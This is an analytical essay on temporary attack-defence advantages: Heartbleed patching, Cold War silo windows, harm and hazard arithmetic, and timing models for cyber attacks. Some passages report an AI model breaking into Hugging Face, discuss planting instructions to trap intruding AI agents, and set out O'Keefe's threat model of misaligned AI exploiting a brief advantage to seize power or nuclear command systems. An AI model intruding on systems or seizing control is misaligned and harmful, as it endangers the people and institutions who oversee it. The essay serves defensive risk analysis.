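# Temporary advantages in attack and defence: how adaptation lags create risk

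## Why attack and defence adapt at different speeds

When one side in a contest gains a new method of attack or defence, it has a temporary advantage until the other side adapts. That advantage can account for most of the damage in the contest, even if it disappears completely once both sides have adapted. The problem occurs in computer security, military planning and public health, and most of its vocabulary comes from the first two.

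### Heartbleed, date by date

OpenSSL is a free software library that web servers use to encrypt their connections. In early 2014 it contained a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use, which became known as Heartbleed. Anyone could send an OpenSSL server a short test message and get the same message back. The server did not check the length the sender stated against the message's actual length, so a sender who overstated it also received up to about 64 kilobytes of adjacent data from the server's memory. That data could include passwords and the secret keys with which a site proves its identity. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues reconstructed the flaw's history and scanned the web repeatedly to see who had fixed it.

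| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March 2012 | OpenSSL releases the version that contains the flaw |
| 21 March 2014 | Neel Mehta of Google finds it; Google fixes its own servers the same day |
| 31 March | CloudFlare, which carries traffic for many websites, learns of it privately and fixes its servers |
| 2 April | Codenomicon, a security firm, finds it independently |
| 7 April | OpenSSL publishes the flaw and a patch together |
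| 8 April | The first known attempt to exploit it, about 21 and a half hours after disclosure |
| 9 April | 11.5% of encrypted sites among the million most popular are still vulnerable |
| 4 June | 3.1% are still vulnerable |

An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. A patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability, but it protects a machine only once somebody installs it. Both were simple for Heartbleed, since an attacker only had to put one false number in a message, and the patch added a single check that discarded such messages.

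A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a patch exists. An n-day is one already disclosed or patched but still open on machines that nobody has updated. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* draws the line between them at a public patch, whereas Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș drew it at public disclosure, in a paper whose abstract appears in Schneier's *Studying Zero-Day Attacks* (2012). Heartbleed was publicly disclosed and patched on the same day, 7 April. Durumeric and colleagues searched stored traffic from four networks and found no attempt to exploit it before that date, so all the exploitation they saw was of an n-day. This is good evidence that nobody who knew about Heartbleed early was scanning the internet at large for it, but much weaker evidence that nobody used it for a few careful thefts.

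The *adaptation lag* is the time between one side gaining a new method and the other side having an effective answer in use. Attackers in general gained this method on 7 April, when the flaw was disclosed. Google had its answer in place more than two weeks earlier, so it had no lag. All but five of the hundred most visited sites were safe within 22 hours, but several per cent of the million most popular encrypted sites took longer than eight weeks. *Coverage*, the share of targets protected at a given moment, summarises these different lags. Among the million sites, coverage was already between 45% and 76% at disclosure, because many ran other software or a version too old to have the flaw. It was 88.5% two days later and 96.9% on 4 June. The scanner sometimes missed vulnerable machines, so true coverage was slightly lower.

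A *window* is the period in which one side can use a method and the other has not yet adapted. The window for attackers to exploit Heartbleed opened when the bug was disclosed. It narrowed quickly as operators patched their systems, but patching levelled off after about two weeks and left some systems vulnerable.

The last quantity is the *harm rate*, the expected harm per unit of time if no target had protection. It depends on how many attackers there are, what they want and how much they gain from each success. Counting attacks is a poor way to estimate it. Of the 5,948 exploit attempts that Durumeric and colleagues recorded, 3,964 came from one public service that tested whether sites were vulnerable.

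### The present leader and the eventual balance

The *long-run balance* is the relative ease of attack and defence once both sides have adapted. For Heartbleed it entirely favoured the defender, since a server with the added check does not leak memory in this way however skilled the attacker is. On the evening of 7 April, however, attackers had the advantage, because between a quarter and a half of popular encrypted sites were open to anybody who had read the announcement. Knowing the balance at these two points does not tell us how much attackers took between that evening and the time both sides had adapted.

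Reaching an eventual balance between attack and defence does not undo the harm done before then. An attacker who copied a server's secret key on 8 April still had it after the owner installed the patch, so the owner also needed to issue a new key and a new certificate (the document that ties a key to a site). Of the popular sites still vulnerable on 9 April, only about 10% replaced their certificates within a month, and 14% of those kept the old key, so they gained no protection from the change.

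Two flaws can start and end with about the same share of systems fixed, yet be fixed at different speeds in between. A bug disclosed in 2008 in Debian's version of OpenSSL had cut the number of possible keys to a few hundred thousand, few enough for an attacker to list them all. Durumeric and colleagues compared its repair with that of Heartbleed, starting from about the ninth day after disclosure. Owners fixed Heartbleed somewhat faster and kept up a faster rate, perhaps because of the publicity. The total harm from a flaw depends on the share of systems fixed at each moment and the rate of harm at that moment.

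The balance is also hard to define. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists several things people mean by it, including the money each side must spend, the extent of the damage, inconvenience and the power to coerce. He doubts that a single definition is feasible or even desirable. A claim about the balance is also separate from a claim about a temporary advantage, and either can be true without the other. Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist, makes both kinds of claim in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*. He predicts that attackers will benefit for a time from organisations that are slow to adopt AI, but that defenders will gain more from AI in the end.

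### Causes of unequal speed

An attacker needs only one route that works, while a defender has to find the flaw, write and test a fix, distribute it and get many separate owners to install it. A delay at any step delays everything after it. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* cites earlier research that concluded a defender must work much harder than a dedicated attacker to prevent a single penetration. It also cites a finding that testing large systems for bugs soon brings diminishing returns, once the obvious ones are gone.

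Lohn gives the example of a strong defender who finds and blocks a million likely techniques and vulnerabilities, and a weak attacker who finds only a thousand. If the defender has missed even one of the thousand, the attacker has a way in. The argument depends on the two searches being partly independent, because the attacker has no way in if the defender finds everything the attacker does. When an intrusion requires exploiting several flaws in a row, the attacker also risks exposing their methods with each failed attempt.

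An attacker whose program crashes can also usually try again, while a defender has to keep the system running. Lohn's example is the 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed computers and grounded airlines. Dumitraș (2015) describes the conflict this creates for designers of updating systems, which have to shorten exposure to exploits without breaking other software on the same machine. Some of the delay is therefore sensible. Even after a patch is installed, a machine may still be exposed, because its owner may have overlooked a second copy of the program or may later install an application that brings the old code back.

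Attackers and defenders learn of a disclosed flaw at the same time, but defenders then have more to find out. An attacker needs to find only one machine that is still open, and can scan for it, while an operator has to find every open machine they are responsible for. Three weeks after the Heartbleed announcement, Durumeric and colleagues e-mailed half of the network operators who still had vulnerable machines and held back the e-mails to the other half. After eight days, 39.5% of the first group had begun patching, against 26.8% of the second. All seventeen operators who answered a follow-up survey had already known about the flaw. Their most common explanations for not having patched the machines were that their own scans had missed them or that they did not control them directly. The sample is small, and people who answer such surveys are probably more diligent than most, but the answers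 fit the result of the experiment.

Defenders also have informational advantages. They know their networks better than outsiders do and can monitor them. They outnumber attackers, and when one defender detects a technique, an automatic update can help the rest detect it too. Attackers who share their tools risk letting defenders learn from them.

Defence costs money. Durumeric and colleagues note that OpenSSL protected a large part of the web on negligible funding, and they think a code review would probably have caught the Heartbleed flaw. CloudFlare hesitated to revoke its customers' old certificates because it estimated that the extra network traffic would cost about $400,000 a month. Other certificate owners probably did not revoke theirs because nobody could show that their own keys had been stolen. Small organisations cannot afford the best defenders, and an attacker with no particular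 target can look for the worst-defended among them.

Defenders may also need approval to wipe an infected computer, stop a program or buy a new tool, while a criminal gang needs no one's permission. Rules aimed at attackers can also hinder defenders. Maschmeyer describes an example from July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a machine-learning platform. Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with Anthropic's models, but safeguards meant to stop attackers from misusing those models blocked the work. The company then used Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

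The attacker is not always the faster side. Lohn lists nine arguments that defence has the advantage and nine that offence does. One of the arguments for defence is that attacks take time. A serious campaign has stages such as reconnaissance, first entry and movement from machine to machine. These stages often depend on one another, so one slow stage delays the rest. Some observers attribute the limited effect of Russian cyberattacks during the 2022 invasion of Ukraine to the short notice the attackers had.

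### When attackers have to catch up

A new defence can also create a temporary advantage, which lasts until attackers adapt. Hardened nuclear missile silos are an example. The Soviet silos of the late 1960s were extremely vulnerable to nearby nuclear explosions. After a long internal dispute, the Soviet leadership decided to put its new multiple-warhead missiles into hardened silos so that enough would survive an American first strike to retaliate. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) uses Soviet archives to show that this protection spread gradually, with about 40% of the 1,400 silos still "soft" in 1979. Even so, US intelligence estimated in 1978 that some 650 of the missiles could survive an American attack.

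An attacker needs more accurate missiles to destroy hardened silos, and these took years to build and deploy. According to the Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM ‘Window of Vulnerability’ Still Lingers*, Soviet and Chinese silos became vulnerable when the United States deployed two accurate missiles, the MX in 1986 and the Trident II in 1990. Both countries responded by moving a significant part of their forces onto mobile launchers, so the attacker had to adapt again.

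Maschmeyer suggests a software counterpart. Because AI agents are easy to deceive, defenders could build systems that mislead an intruding agent, waste its resources and trap it with planted instructions. Such a defence would work until attackers learned to steer their agents past it, and nobody knows how long that would take.

### From the missile debate to the life cycle of a flaw

The phrase "window of vulnerability" became prominent in the United States in the late 1970s, in an argument about whether American missile silos could survive a Soviet attack. Soviet missiles were growing in number and carrying more warheads, and a common claim was that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90% of American land-based missiles with as few as 210 of its own. The window was expected to open in the early 1980s, when Soviet missiles became accurate enough, and close in the middle or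 late 1980s, when new American missiles entered service. According to *The Nitze Scenario*, the defence strategist Paul Nitze worried less about the strike itself than about the possibility that a president who knew the silos could not survive might back down in a crisis. TIME's *Closing a Window, Slowly* presented Ronald Reagan's decision to build the MX missile and the B-1 bomber as a move to close the window.

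Podvig's archival evidence indicates that the window of vulnerability never opened. American analysts believed that half the warheads of the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s would land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets. In Soviet flight tests the figure was about 400 metres, a difference that matters a great deal against a hardened silo. The Soviet Union deployed missiles with the accuracy that the Americans feared only from 1988. On Podvig's reconstruction, it barely reached the capability expected for the early 1980s in 1991, so the date on which the whole alarm rested was wrong by about a decade.

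Critics at the time also pointed out that American submarines and bombers would have survived to retaliate, so the Soviet Union could hardly have used the advantage even if the date had been right. The method might have existed, but the expected harm from it would have stayed low.

The remedy was also delayed. The Pentagon wanted to shuttle 200 MX missiles among 5,000 shelters in Nevada and Utah so that nobody could tell which were occupied, but both states refused. Eventually 50 of the missiles went into existing silos.

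Computer security researchers took up the phrase in a more measurable form. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) describes the life of a software flaw as a series of states. At *birth*, a developer introduces the flaw, usually by accident, and the product goes into use. *Discovery* comes next, then *disclosure*, sometimes almost at the same moment. Three more states follow in any order: *correction*, when a patch appears; *publicity*, when the news spreads widely; and *scripting*, when someone packages the exploit so that people with little skill can use it. *Death* comes when the number of machines still open to the flaw becomes insignificant. In practice, owners retiring old machines and attackers losing interest contribute as much to this as patching does.

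The three researchers tested the model on incidents reported from 1996 to 1999 to the CERT Coordination Center, an American clearing house for security incidents. They used the three vulnerabilities with the most incidents. One was in phf, a small directory program that came with popular web servers. Jennifer Myers disclosed it on 5 February 1996, and advisories with corrections came out within weeks. A script to exploit it appeared in June, and intrusions rose sharply in August and continued until November 1998. Intrusions through a flaw in BIND, the software that translates internet names into addresses, lasted about six months. Both flaws had a complete fix almost from the start. Arbaugh and colleagues attribute the shorter period of BIND intrusions to more active management of BIND machines, which are part of the internet's basic infrastructure.

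In all three cases that Arbaugh and colleagues studied, a patch was available at least a month before the first reported intrusions, and the large rise in intrusions came after the attack had been scripted. They concluded that automation, more than disclosure, sets off widespread attacks, though they granted that a flaw must be disclosed before anyone can script an attack on it. Their data cover only intrusions that sites noticed and chose to report, and interest in reporting faded as a flaw grew old, so intrusions may have continued for longer than the record shows.

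## When the temporary period outweighs the long-run balance

A new technology may help attackers more at first and defenders more in the end. Both outcomes have been predicted for Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from 2026. Anthropic, which built it, reports that the model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company hopes that Project Glasswing, its programme for using the model defensively, will help give defenders a durable advantage. However, according to daily.dev's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Anthropic's technical post, the transition may favour attackers even though defenders will benefit more in the long term, and over 99% of the vulnerabilities still had no patch. If both predictions are right, the overall effect on security depends on how much harm attackers do during the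 transition.

The argument that a temporary advantage can matter more than the eventual balance has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A new method of attack harms only targets that have no protection against it.
2. When the method appears, many targets have no protection, and coverage takes time to grow.
3. Total harm is the sum of the harm at every moment, so later safety does not cancel harm already done.
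4. Over the period that people care about, attackers can sometimes do more harm in the window than a better long-run balance prevents afterwards.
5. Therefore a technology can do more harm than an alternative even if defence against it is stronger in the long run.

People who disagree about a particular technology usually disagree about the fourth premise, which depends on quantities.

### Adding up the harm

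Let $t$ be the time since the method appeared. The expected harm up to a horizon $H$ is

$$\int_0^H h(t)\,\bigl(1 - c(t)\bigr)\,dt$$

$H$ is the date at which we stop counting harm. It might be three years away for a company choosing software, or a century away for a government thinking about weapons. The harm rate, $h(t)$, is the harm that attackers would do per unit of time at time $t$ if no target had protection. It is zero until attackers have a working method and want to use it. Coverage, $c(t)$, is the share of targets that have protection at time $t$, from 0 to 1. The share still open is $1 - c(t)$, and multiplying it by $h(t)$ gives the harm rate that remains. The integral adds up this remaining harm from time 0 to $H$. If attackers would do 50 units of harm on some day with no protection anywhere, and coverage is 80%, that day adds 10 units to the total.

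The total is the area under the curve of $h(t)(1 - c(t))$ plotted against time. A window appears as a hump near the start, and the long-run balance determines the height at which the curve settles. A long, low tail can have as much area as a tall, narrow hump.

Heartbleed may have done more harm in the eight weeks that followed the first two days after disclosure than in those two days. At most 55% of popular encrypted sites were vulnerable during the first two days, which is an average of at most 1.1 days of exposure per site. At least 3.1% were vulnerable during the next eight weeks, which is an average of at least 1.7 days. The later period therefore did more harm if the harm per day of exposure was constant. But that rate was probably higher at the start, since the most visited sites were among the first to be safe and those still vulnerable in May were probably worth less to an attacker.

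That example shows a limit of the formula, which treats every target as equally valuable. If targets differ in value, coverage should be the protected share of the value at risk, which is harder to measure than a share of machines. The harm rate may also depend on coverage, for instance if attackers lose interest once few targets remain. This dependence is stronger for an infectious disease, because each infection can cause others.

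### A case where people recover

Suppose technology A leads to 100 units of harm a month for three months and 1 unit a month after that, while technology B leads to 10 units a month throughout. These figures and those in the comparisons below are illustrative. In the formula, A could have a constant harm rate of 100, with coverage of 0% for the first three months and 99% afterwards. B could have a harm rate of 20, with coverage staying at 50%.

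| Months since the start | Total harm from A | Total harm from B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 30 |
| 12 | 309 | 120 |
| 33 | 330 | 330 |
| 60 | 357 | 600 |
| 120 | 417 | 1,200 |

After three months, A has done 270 units more harm than B. From then on it does 9 units a month less than B, so their totals are equal after another 30 months. A is therefore worse over any horizon shorter than 33 months and better over any longer one. Over ten years, it does about a third as much harm as B.

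The date at which the two draw level has a simple formula. Let $w$ be the length of A's window, $a$ its rate of harm in the window, $r$ its rate afterwards and $b$ the constant rate for B. If $a$ is larger than $b$ and $b$ is larger than $r$, the totals are equal at

$$T = \frac{w\,(a - r)}{b - r}$$

With the figures above, this is 3 × 99 ÷ 9, or 33 months. Making the eventual defence against A perfect, so that $r$ falls from 1 to 0, brings the date forward only to month 30. Shortening the window from three months to two brings it forward to month 22. The shorter window saves 99 units, all of them in the third month. The perfect defence saves 1 unit a month, so it would take more than eight years to save as much. Someone with a short horizon should therefore care more about how soon the defence arrives than about how good it finally becomes.

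The result also depends on A staying in use. If a new method of attack ends that use in the second year, A never makes up for the harm done in its first three months.

### A case where some do not recover

Weighing early harm against later safety makes sense if the victim can recover from the early harm. A society that collapses can't benefit from later safety, so the useful measure is the chance of getting through the temporary period without such a catastrophe.

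A *hazard* is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred so far. A hazard of 0.2 a year, kept up for a year, gives about an 18% chance of catastrophe in that year. If $\lambda(t)$ is the hazard at time $t$, the chance of surviving to the horizon is

$$S(H) = e^{-\Lambda(H)}, \qquad \Lambda(H) = \int_0^H \lambda(t)\,dt$$

Here $\Lambda(H)$ is the *cumulative hazard*, the hazard added up over time. It has the same form as the harm integral, with $\lambda(t)$ in place of $h(t)(1 - c(t))$. Protection can lower a hazard in the same way it lowers a rate of harm.

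Suppose A has a yearly hazard of 0.2 for two years and 0.001 afterwards, while B has a yearly hazard of 0.01 throughout. A's cumulative hazard over the first two years is 0.4, so its chance of surviving them is $e^{-0.4}$, or about 67%.

| Years since the start | Chance of survival with A | Chance of survival with B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 98% |
| 10 | 66% | 90% |
| 44 | 64% | 64% |
| 100 | 61% | 37% |

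The formula for $T$ also applies here, with hazards in place of rates of harm. B's cumulative hazard catches up with A's after 2 × 0.199 ÷ 0.009 years, or about 44 years. Someone planning for the next few decades should prefer B, although A is ten times safer in every year after the first two.

The arithmetic is the same as in the recoverable case, but there everybody who chose A is better off after month 33, whereas here about a third of the societies that choose A never reach its safe period. An early catastrophe also takes away more years than a late one. If the aim is to maximise the expected number of years before a catastrophe, counted up to some horizon, A overtakes B only when that horizon reaches about 96 years.

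Over several centuries, A is better on either count, but only if B's hazard never falls. If people used twenty years under B to reduce its hazard to 0.001 as well, B's cumulative hazard would always stay below A's. The comparison therefore favours A most when the choice is permanent, but the choice between using a technology now and using it after preparing defences usually isn't permanent.

Two papers on the pace of AI development use the same mathematics with far more concentrated hazards. In the main scenario of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), development that nobody slows down has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. Three quarters of that hazard falls in the last three months of a rapid rise in AI capability, so a society that reached those months would have only about a 35% chance of surviving them. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier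 Compute* (2026) uses a scenario with the same overall probability and sets its rate of safety learning to match a judgement about risk. Both papers assume the 75%, so their agreement is not evidence that the danger is that high or comes so late.

A high hazard in the window does not by itself favour slower development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that speeding up technology in general may raise the risk in each year while lowering the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, because society would spend less time at each dangerous level of technology and would sooner become rich enough to spend heavily on safety. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out that stopping technological progress is not safe if a risky technology already exists. In the example, shortening A's window from two years to one, at the same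 hazard, would raise the chance of surviving it from 67% to 82%.

That benefit depends on where the hazard comes from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* separates state risk, which accumulates with time spent at a given level of capability, from step risk, which comes with each gain in capability. If all of A's hazard were step risk, passing through the window in half the time would double the yearly hazard and leave the chance of survival at 67%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is also about acceleration across all sectors. If attackers become faster while defences take as long as before to approve and install, society faces the higher risk for just as long.

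### What has to be true in the window

A window outweighs the long-run balance only if the harm in it is large enough or irreversible. If A's rate in the recoverable example were 20 units a month instead of 100, A would draw level with B after about six months, and few people would need to think about the window. Irreversible harm makes even a short window important, because a society has to survive the window to benefit from the later balance. Harm to an individual victim can be permanent even when society recovers. For example, a site could replace a key stolen through Heartbleed, but it could not take back passwords an attacker had copied.

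Attackers must also be able and willing to act before defenders adapt. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* distinguishes finding a vulnerability from developing an exploit for it, and an attacker needs to do both. Even a working exploit may not get an attacker through a defended network. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested Mythos Preview on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. Its success indicated that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access. The institute's ranges had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended systems. A harm rate estimated from such tests could be about right for a small firm but much too high for a bank.

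The Soviet strike that Americans feared in the 1970s did not meet this condition, because the Soviet Union lacked the accuracy it needed by the expected date and had little reason to strike.

Finally, coverage has to grow slowly compared with the speed of the attackers. This is likely in industrial control systems, which run equipment such as pumps and power stations. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites a 2024 survey of 150 respondents in which only 15% of organisations patched such systems at least monthly. In most sectors, they patched quarterly or less often. About half of the respondents blamed a shortage of staff or expertise, and about half feared stopping the equipment. If an organisation installs patches once a quarter, a new patch waits a month and a half on average, whereas the first known attempt to exploit Heartbleed came within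 a day of disclosure.

Slowing attackers down prevents a larger share of the harm when defenders use the extra time to protect machines quickly. Suppose that attackers would do 100 units of harm a month if no machine had protection, and that owners protect half of the remaining unprotected machines every month. If attackers start at once, they do about 144 units of harm in total. If they need three months to prepare, only an eighth of the machines are still unprotected when they begin, and the total is 18 units. If owners instead take six months to protect each half, the totals are about 866 units without the delay and 612 with it, so the same delay prevents less than a third of the harm.

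### Passing through a range that favours attack

A temporary advantage can arise even if neither side adapts more slowly than the other. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In one of their models, a system contains $N$ undiscovered vulnerabilities, each unit of effort finds one of them on average, and the two sides search independently. If the attacker puts in effort $A$ and the defender effort $D$, the expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows is

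$$\min(N, A) \times \frac{N - \min(N, D)}{N}$$

With ten flaws and equal effort, the attacker can expect to find 0.9 flaws that the defender has missed when each side invests one unit, 2.5 when each invests five, and none when each invests ten. At low investment the two sides seldom find the same flaws, so more searching by both helps the attacker, but at high investment the defender has found nearly everything. The result concerns levels of investment, not time, and the general version of the model has only one round, so it cannot represent coverage that changes over time. But a society whose tools for finding flaws keep improving may pass through the range that favours attack. Going from one unit to ten takes a little over three years if capability doubles every year, and about 24 years if it grows by 10% a year. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought this a plausible path for automated vulnerability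 discovery, with attackers gaining first and defenders later. They added that automated tools might tend to find the same flaws, which would help defenders and could cancel the attackers' early gain. Defenders also reach the favourable range only if they find flaws faster than developers introduce new ones. In some contests that range may not exist. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect missile attacks on a ship to become more effective as both sides add missiles, because defensive missiles sometimes miss and too many of them would get in each other's way.

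### Does the balance ever change much?

If new technology rarely upsets the balance between attack and defence, large temporary advantages should be rare too. Maxwell Tabarrok's *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* argues from history that the balance is stable. The cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor come to endanger a large part of the online economy. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by six orders of magnitude with no noticeable change in biological attacks. Deaths in war per head of population vary greatly from year to year but show almost no trend between 1400 and 2013, although weapons advanced from swords to nuclear bombs over that period.

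Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that every attacker is also a defender. An invading army has to hold what it takes, and hackers need to protect their own machines. A technology that makes attack easier therefore both helps and hurts each side. He allows that AI could differ from earlier technologies, or that some threshold may lie ahead, but thinks either claim needs a lot of evidence.

Cullen O'Keefe's *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* (2024) agrees that people often use the concept of an offense-defense balance carelessly, but argues that deaths in war do not measure it. The balance usually describes how easily one particular state could take territory from another. Wars in which defence has the advantage can drag on and kill more people, as the First World War did. Changes in territory might be a better measure, and they look less stable than deaths. Four countries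 now control about 30% of the world's land, a share that no four political groups could have come close to 100,000 years ago.

The link between the balance and the frequency of war is also uncertain. The conventional view is that easier attack makes war more likely, but James Fearon's *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) argues that the record of changes in military technology and organisation suggests the reverse. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's summary of his argument, the results of war may be less predictable when attack is easy, so cautious leaders may avoid starting one. If so, the balance could change greatly while the number of deaths stayed flat.

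O'Keefe's most important reply is that a weaker side can lose everything even if the balance does not permanently favour attack. Its opponent only needs a large enough advantage at one moment. History has many examples of states and societies that were conquered or wiped out, and they are no better off if the conqueror later has to defend its gains. O'Keefe is mainly concerned with misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue goals people did not intend. He fears that such a system could use a brief advantage to take power permanently.

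Readers of Tabarrok's post made a related point about the chart of war deaths. Each step up its logarithmic scale multiplies the number of deaths, so large swings look modest. One reader saw the line moving between roughly 1 and 100 deaths a year per 100,000 people. A single year at the higher rate adds as many deaths as a century at the lower one. Harm can therefore tend to return to its average even if most of it falls in a few short periods. The same is true of the first comparison above. Over ten years, A averages about 3.5 units of harm a month and B averages 10, so someone who looked only at the ten-year averages would see an improvement and miss A's three months at 100.

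The evidence from computer security has a different weakness, because people put valuable things online only when they expect to be able to protect them. The share they lose may therefore stay small however the balance between attack and defence changes. That balance has also shifted a long way towards defence at least once. In the Second World War, teams of experts could break an enemy's codes, whereas today anyone can download free encryption software that probably no government can break directly. Another reader pointed out that the historical record has survivorship bias, since nobody would be left to compile it after a war that ended civilisation.

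These replies do not refute all of Tabarrok's case. His explanation gives states a reason to look for defences against their own inventions, and O'Keefe accepts that this may produce stability between states, because rivals copy new weapons. But O'Keefe doubts that the explanation applies to an AI system that does not share human weaknesses. Such a system could, for example, make the air unbreathable without much danger to itself, if it no longer needed people to maintain its machines. This is a reason to treat AI as a possible exception, but it rests on an imagined capability and lacks the historical support that Tabarrok offers for his general rule.

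O'Keefe also argues that the worst conflicts have become deadlier. On the same chart, conflicts that killed more than 100 people per 100,000 do not appear before 1600 and appear several times a century afterwards. A commenter suggested that wars now involve more of the world, which would explain part of this trend. Wars in the 1600s could be just as destructive for the countries involved. The English Civil War, for example, killed perhaps 4.5% of the population but barely affected the global figure. The two explanations have different implications for the size of a future window, because O'Keefe attributes the trend to more destructive weapons, while the commenter attributes part of it to more places suffering at once.

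The historical evidence is therefore a better guide to averages over long periods than to the worst few months or years. Forecasts do little to fill this gap. Past attempts to predict changes in the balance often failed, according to War on the Rocks, a defence policy analysis site. Those failures should lower confidence equally in predictions of a dangerous window, such as the missile window of the 1980s, and in assurances that defence will win in the end.

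### Capabilities that nobody uses

Many people and states that could do great damage never do. A commenter on O'Keefe's post observed that weapons able to make the planet unfit for civilisation already exist, and that the defence so far has been to persuade people not to use them. Coverage against a large nuclear attack has been close to zero for decades. If the harm integral used only the weapons' destructive power, it would give an enormous total for those decades, even though no nuclear war took place.

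The objection is right that capability alone does not produce harm. The harm rate $h(t)$ has to include the chance that someone acts. Fear of retaliation has presumably kept that chance low for nuclear weapons. Decades without a nuclear war are evidence of restraint, but they do little to distinguish a yearly hazard of 1% from zero, because a 1% hazard would still leave about a 61% chance of no war over fifty years.

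How far this restraint extends to other technologies depends partly on how many actors can use them. If ten states have a weapon and each has a one in a thousand chance of using it in a given year, the combined hazard is about 0.01 a year. If a million people could use something similar and each had a one in a million chance of doing so, the combined hazard would be 1 a year, or about a 63% chance of at least one use in that year. These figures are also illustrative and assume that each decision is independent. But a technology that spreads widely can be dangerous even if nearly everyone who has it is more restrained than the nuclear states.

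Cheap technology may also need time to reach people who would misuse it. One reader, replying to Tabarrok's point about genome sequencing, estimated that such people had been able to afford it for only about eight years. A terrorist group still can't afford a technology that has gone from a thousand times too expensive to a hundred times too expensive, so most of the long decline in cost provides no evidence about whether anyone would use the capability. Eight years without an attack are some evidence that few people are willing to carry one out, but they can't rule out a rare attack with very large effects.

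Restraint can also fail if control of a weapon passes to someone with different reasons for using or withholding it. In the discussion under O'Keefe's post, one participant asked under what circumstances people could defend nuclear command systems against an AI trying to seize them. If the AI succeeded, the present owners' restraint would no longer matter. The comparison with nuclear weapons also leaves out a pressure specific to temporary advantages. A state with a secure nuclear arsenal loses nothing by leaving it unused for another year, but, as O'Keefe notes, a state whose advantage is about to disappear has a reason to attack while it still can.

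## Deciding when to use an advantage that will not last

An attacker with a new method has to decide when to use it. Using it now brings an immediate gain but usually shows the other side what to defend against. Waiting saves the method for when it would achieve more, but the other side may fix the weakness first, perhaps without knowing that anyone planned to exploit it. The decision matters to defenders too, because the harm rate stays at zero while everyone who has the method waits.

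### Axelrod and Iliev's model

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, treat the choice as one that the holder faces again in every period, for example every year. Their model uses these quantities:

- The *stakes*, $s$, are what the holder would gain by using the method this year. The holder knows this year's stakes and how likely each level is in future years, but not when a high one will come.
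- The *threshold*, $T$, is the lowest level of stakes at which the holder will use the method.
- The *gain*, $G(T)$, is the average stakes in the years when the holder does use it. If the stakes follow the roll of a die and the threshold is 5, the gain is 5.5.
- The *discount factor*, $w$, is what a unit of gain next year is worth today. At 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now.
- *Stealth*, $S$, is the chance that the method will still work next year if the holder uses it now.
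- *Persistence*, $P$, is the chance that it will still work next year if the holder does not use it now.

The value of the method to its holder, $V$, is then

$$V = \Pr(s \ge T)\,\bigl(G(T) + wSV\bigr) + \bigl(1 - \Pr(s \ge T)\bigr)\,wPV$$

The first part covers years in which the stakes reach the threshold. The holder takes the gain and has a chance $S$ of still owning a working method next year. The second part covers years of waiting, which bring no gain but leave a chance $P$ of still owning it. $V$ appears on both sides because a holder whose method survives faces the same choice a year later. Solving for it gives

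$$V = \frac{\Pr(s \ge T)\,G(T)}{1 - wP + \Pr(s \ge T)\,w\,(P - S)}$$

The best threshold maximizes $V$. In any single year, using the method is worth $s + wSV$ and waiting is worth $wPV$. The holder should therefore act if $s$ is at least $w(P - S)V$, which is the future value the holder gives up by revealing the method.

Suppose the stakes are 2 or 10 each year with equal probability, $w$ is 0.9 and $S$ is 0.3. A holder who always uses the method gains an average of 6 a year while it lasts, so the method is worth 6 ÷ 0.73, or about 8.2. Persistence ($P$) does not affect this figure because the holder never waits. If the holder uses the method only when the stakes are 10, it is worth 5 ÷ (0.865 − 0.45$P$).

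| Persistence | Value of waiting for 10 | Value of always using | Chance of losing the method unused while waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.9 | 8.2 | 9% |
| 0.57 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 6.8 | 8.2 | 41% |

At a persistence of 0.9, revealing the method loses about 5.9 in future value, which isn't worth it for stakes of 2. At 0.3, the method is as likely to disappear if the holder waits as if the holder uses it, so the holder gains nothing by passing up stakes of 2. The best policy changes at a persistence of about 0.57.

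Faster defensive adaptation can therefore bring attacks forward. If defenders find and fix more flaws that nobody has exploited, persistence falls, and a holder who was waiting for a crisis has reason to attack in an ordinary year. The defenders still benefit, since the method is now worth about a quarter less to the attacker. But they will see more attacks, and sooner, so they could easily conclude that their security has got worse.

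Faster reaction after an attack has the opposite effect on timing, because it lowers stealth and so favours waiting. With persistence at 0.9, a method with a stealth of 0.85 is worth 25.5 if the holder always uses it and 23.5 if the holder saves it. With a stealth of 0.3, it is worth saving. Axelrod and Iliev found the same pattern with stakes set by rolling a die. When they set stealth to half of persistence and raised persistence from 0.1 to 1, the best threshold for using the method rose from 1 to 4. The threshold fell from 3 to 1 when they held persistence at 0.8 and raised stealth from 0.1 to 0.8.

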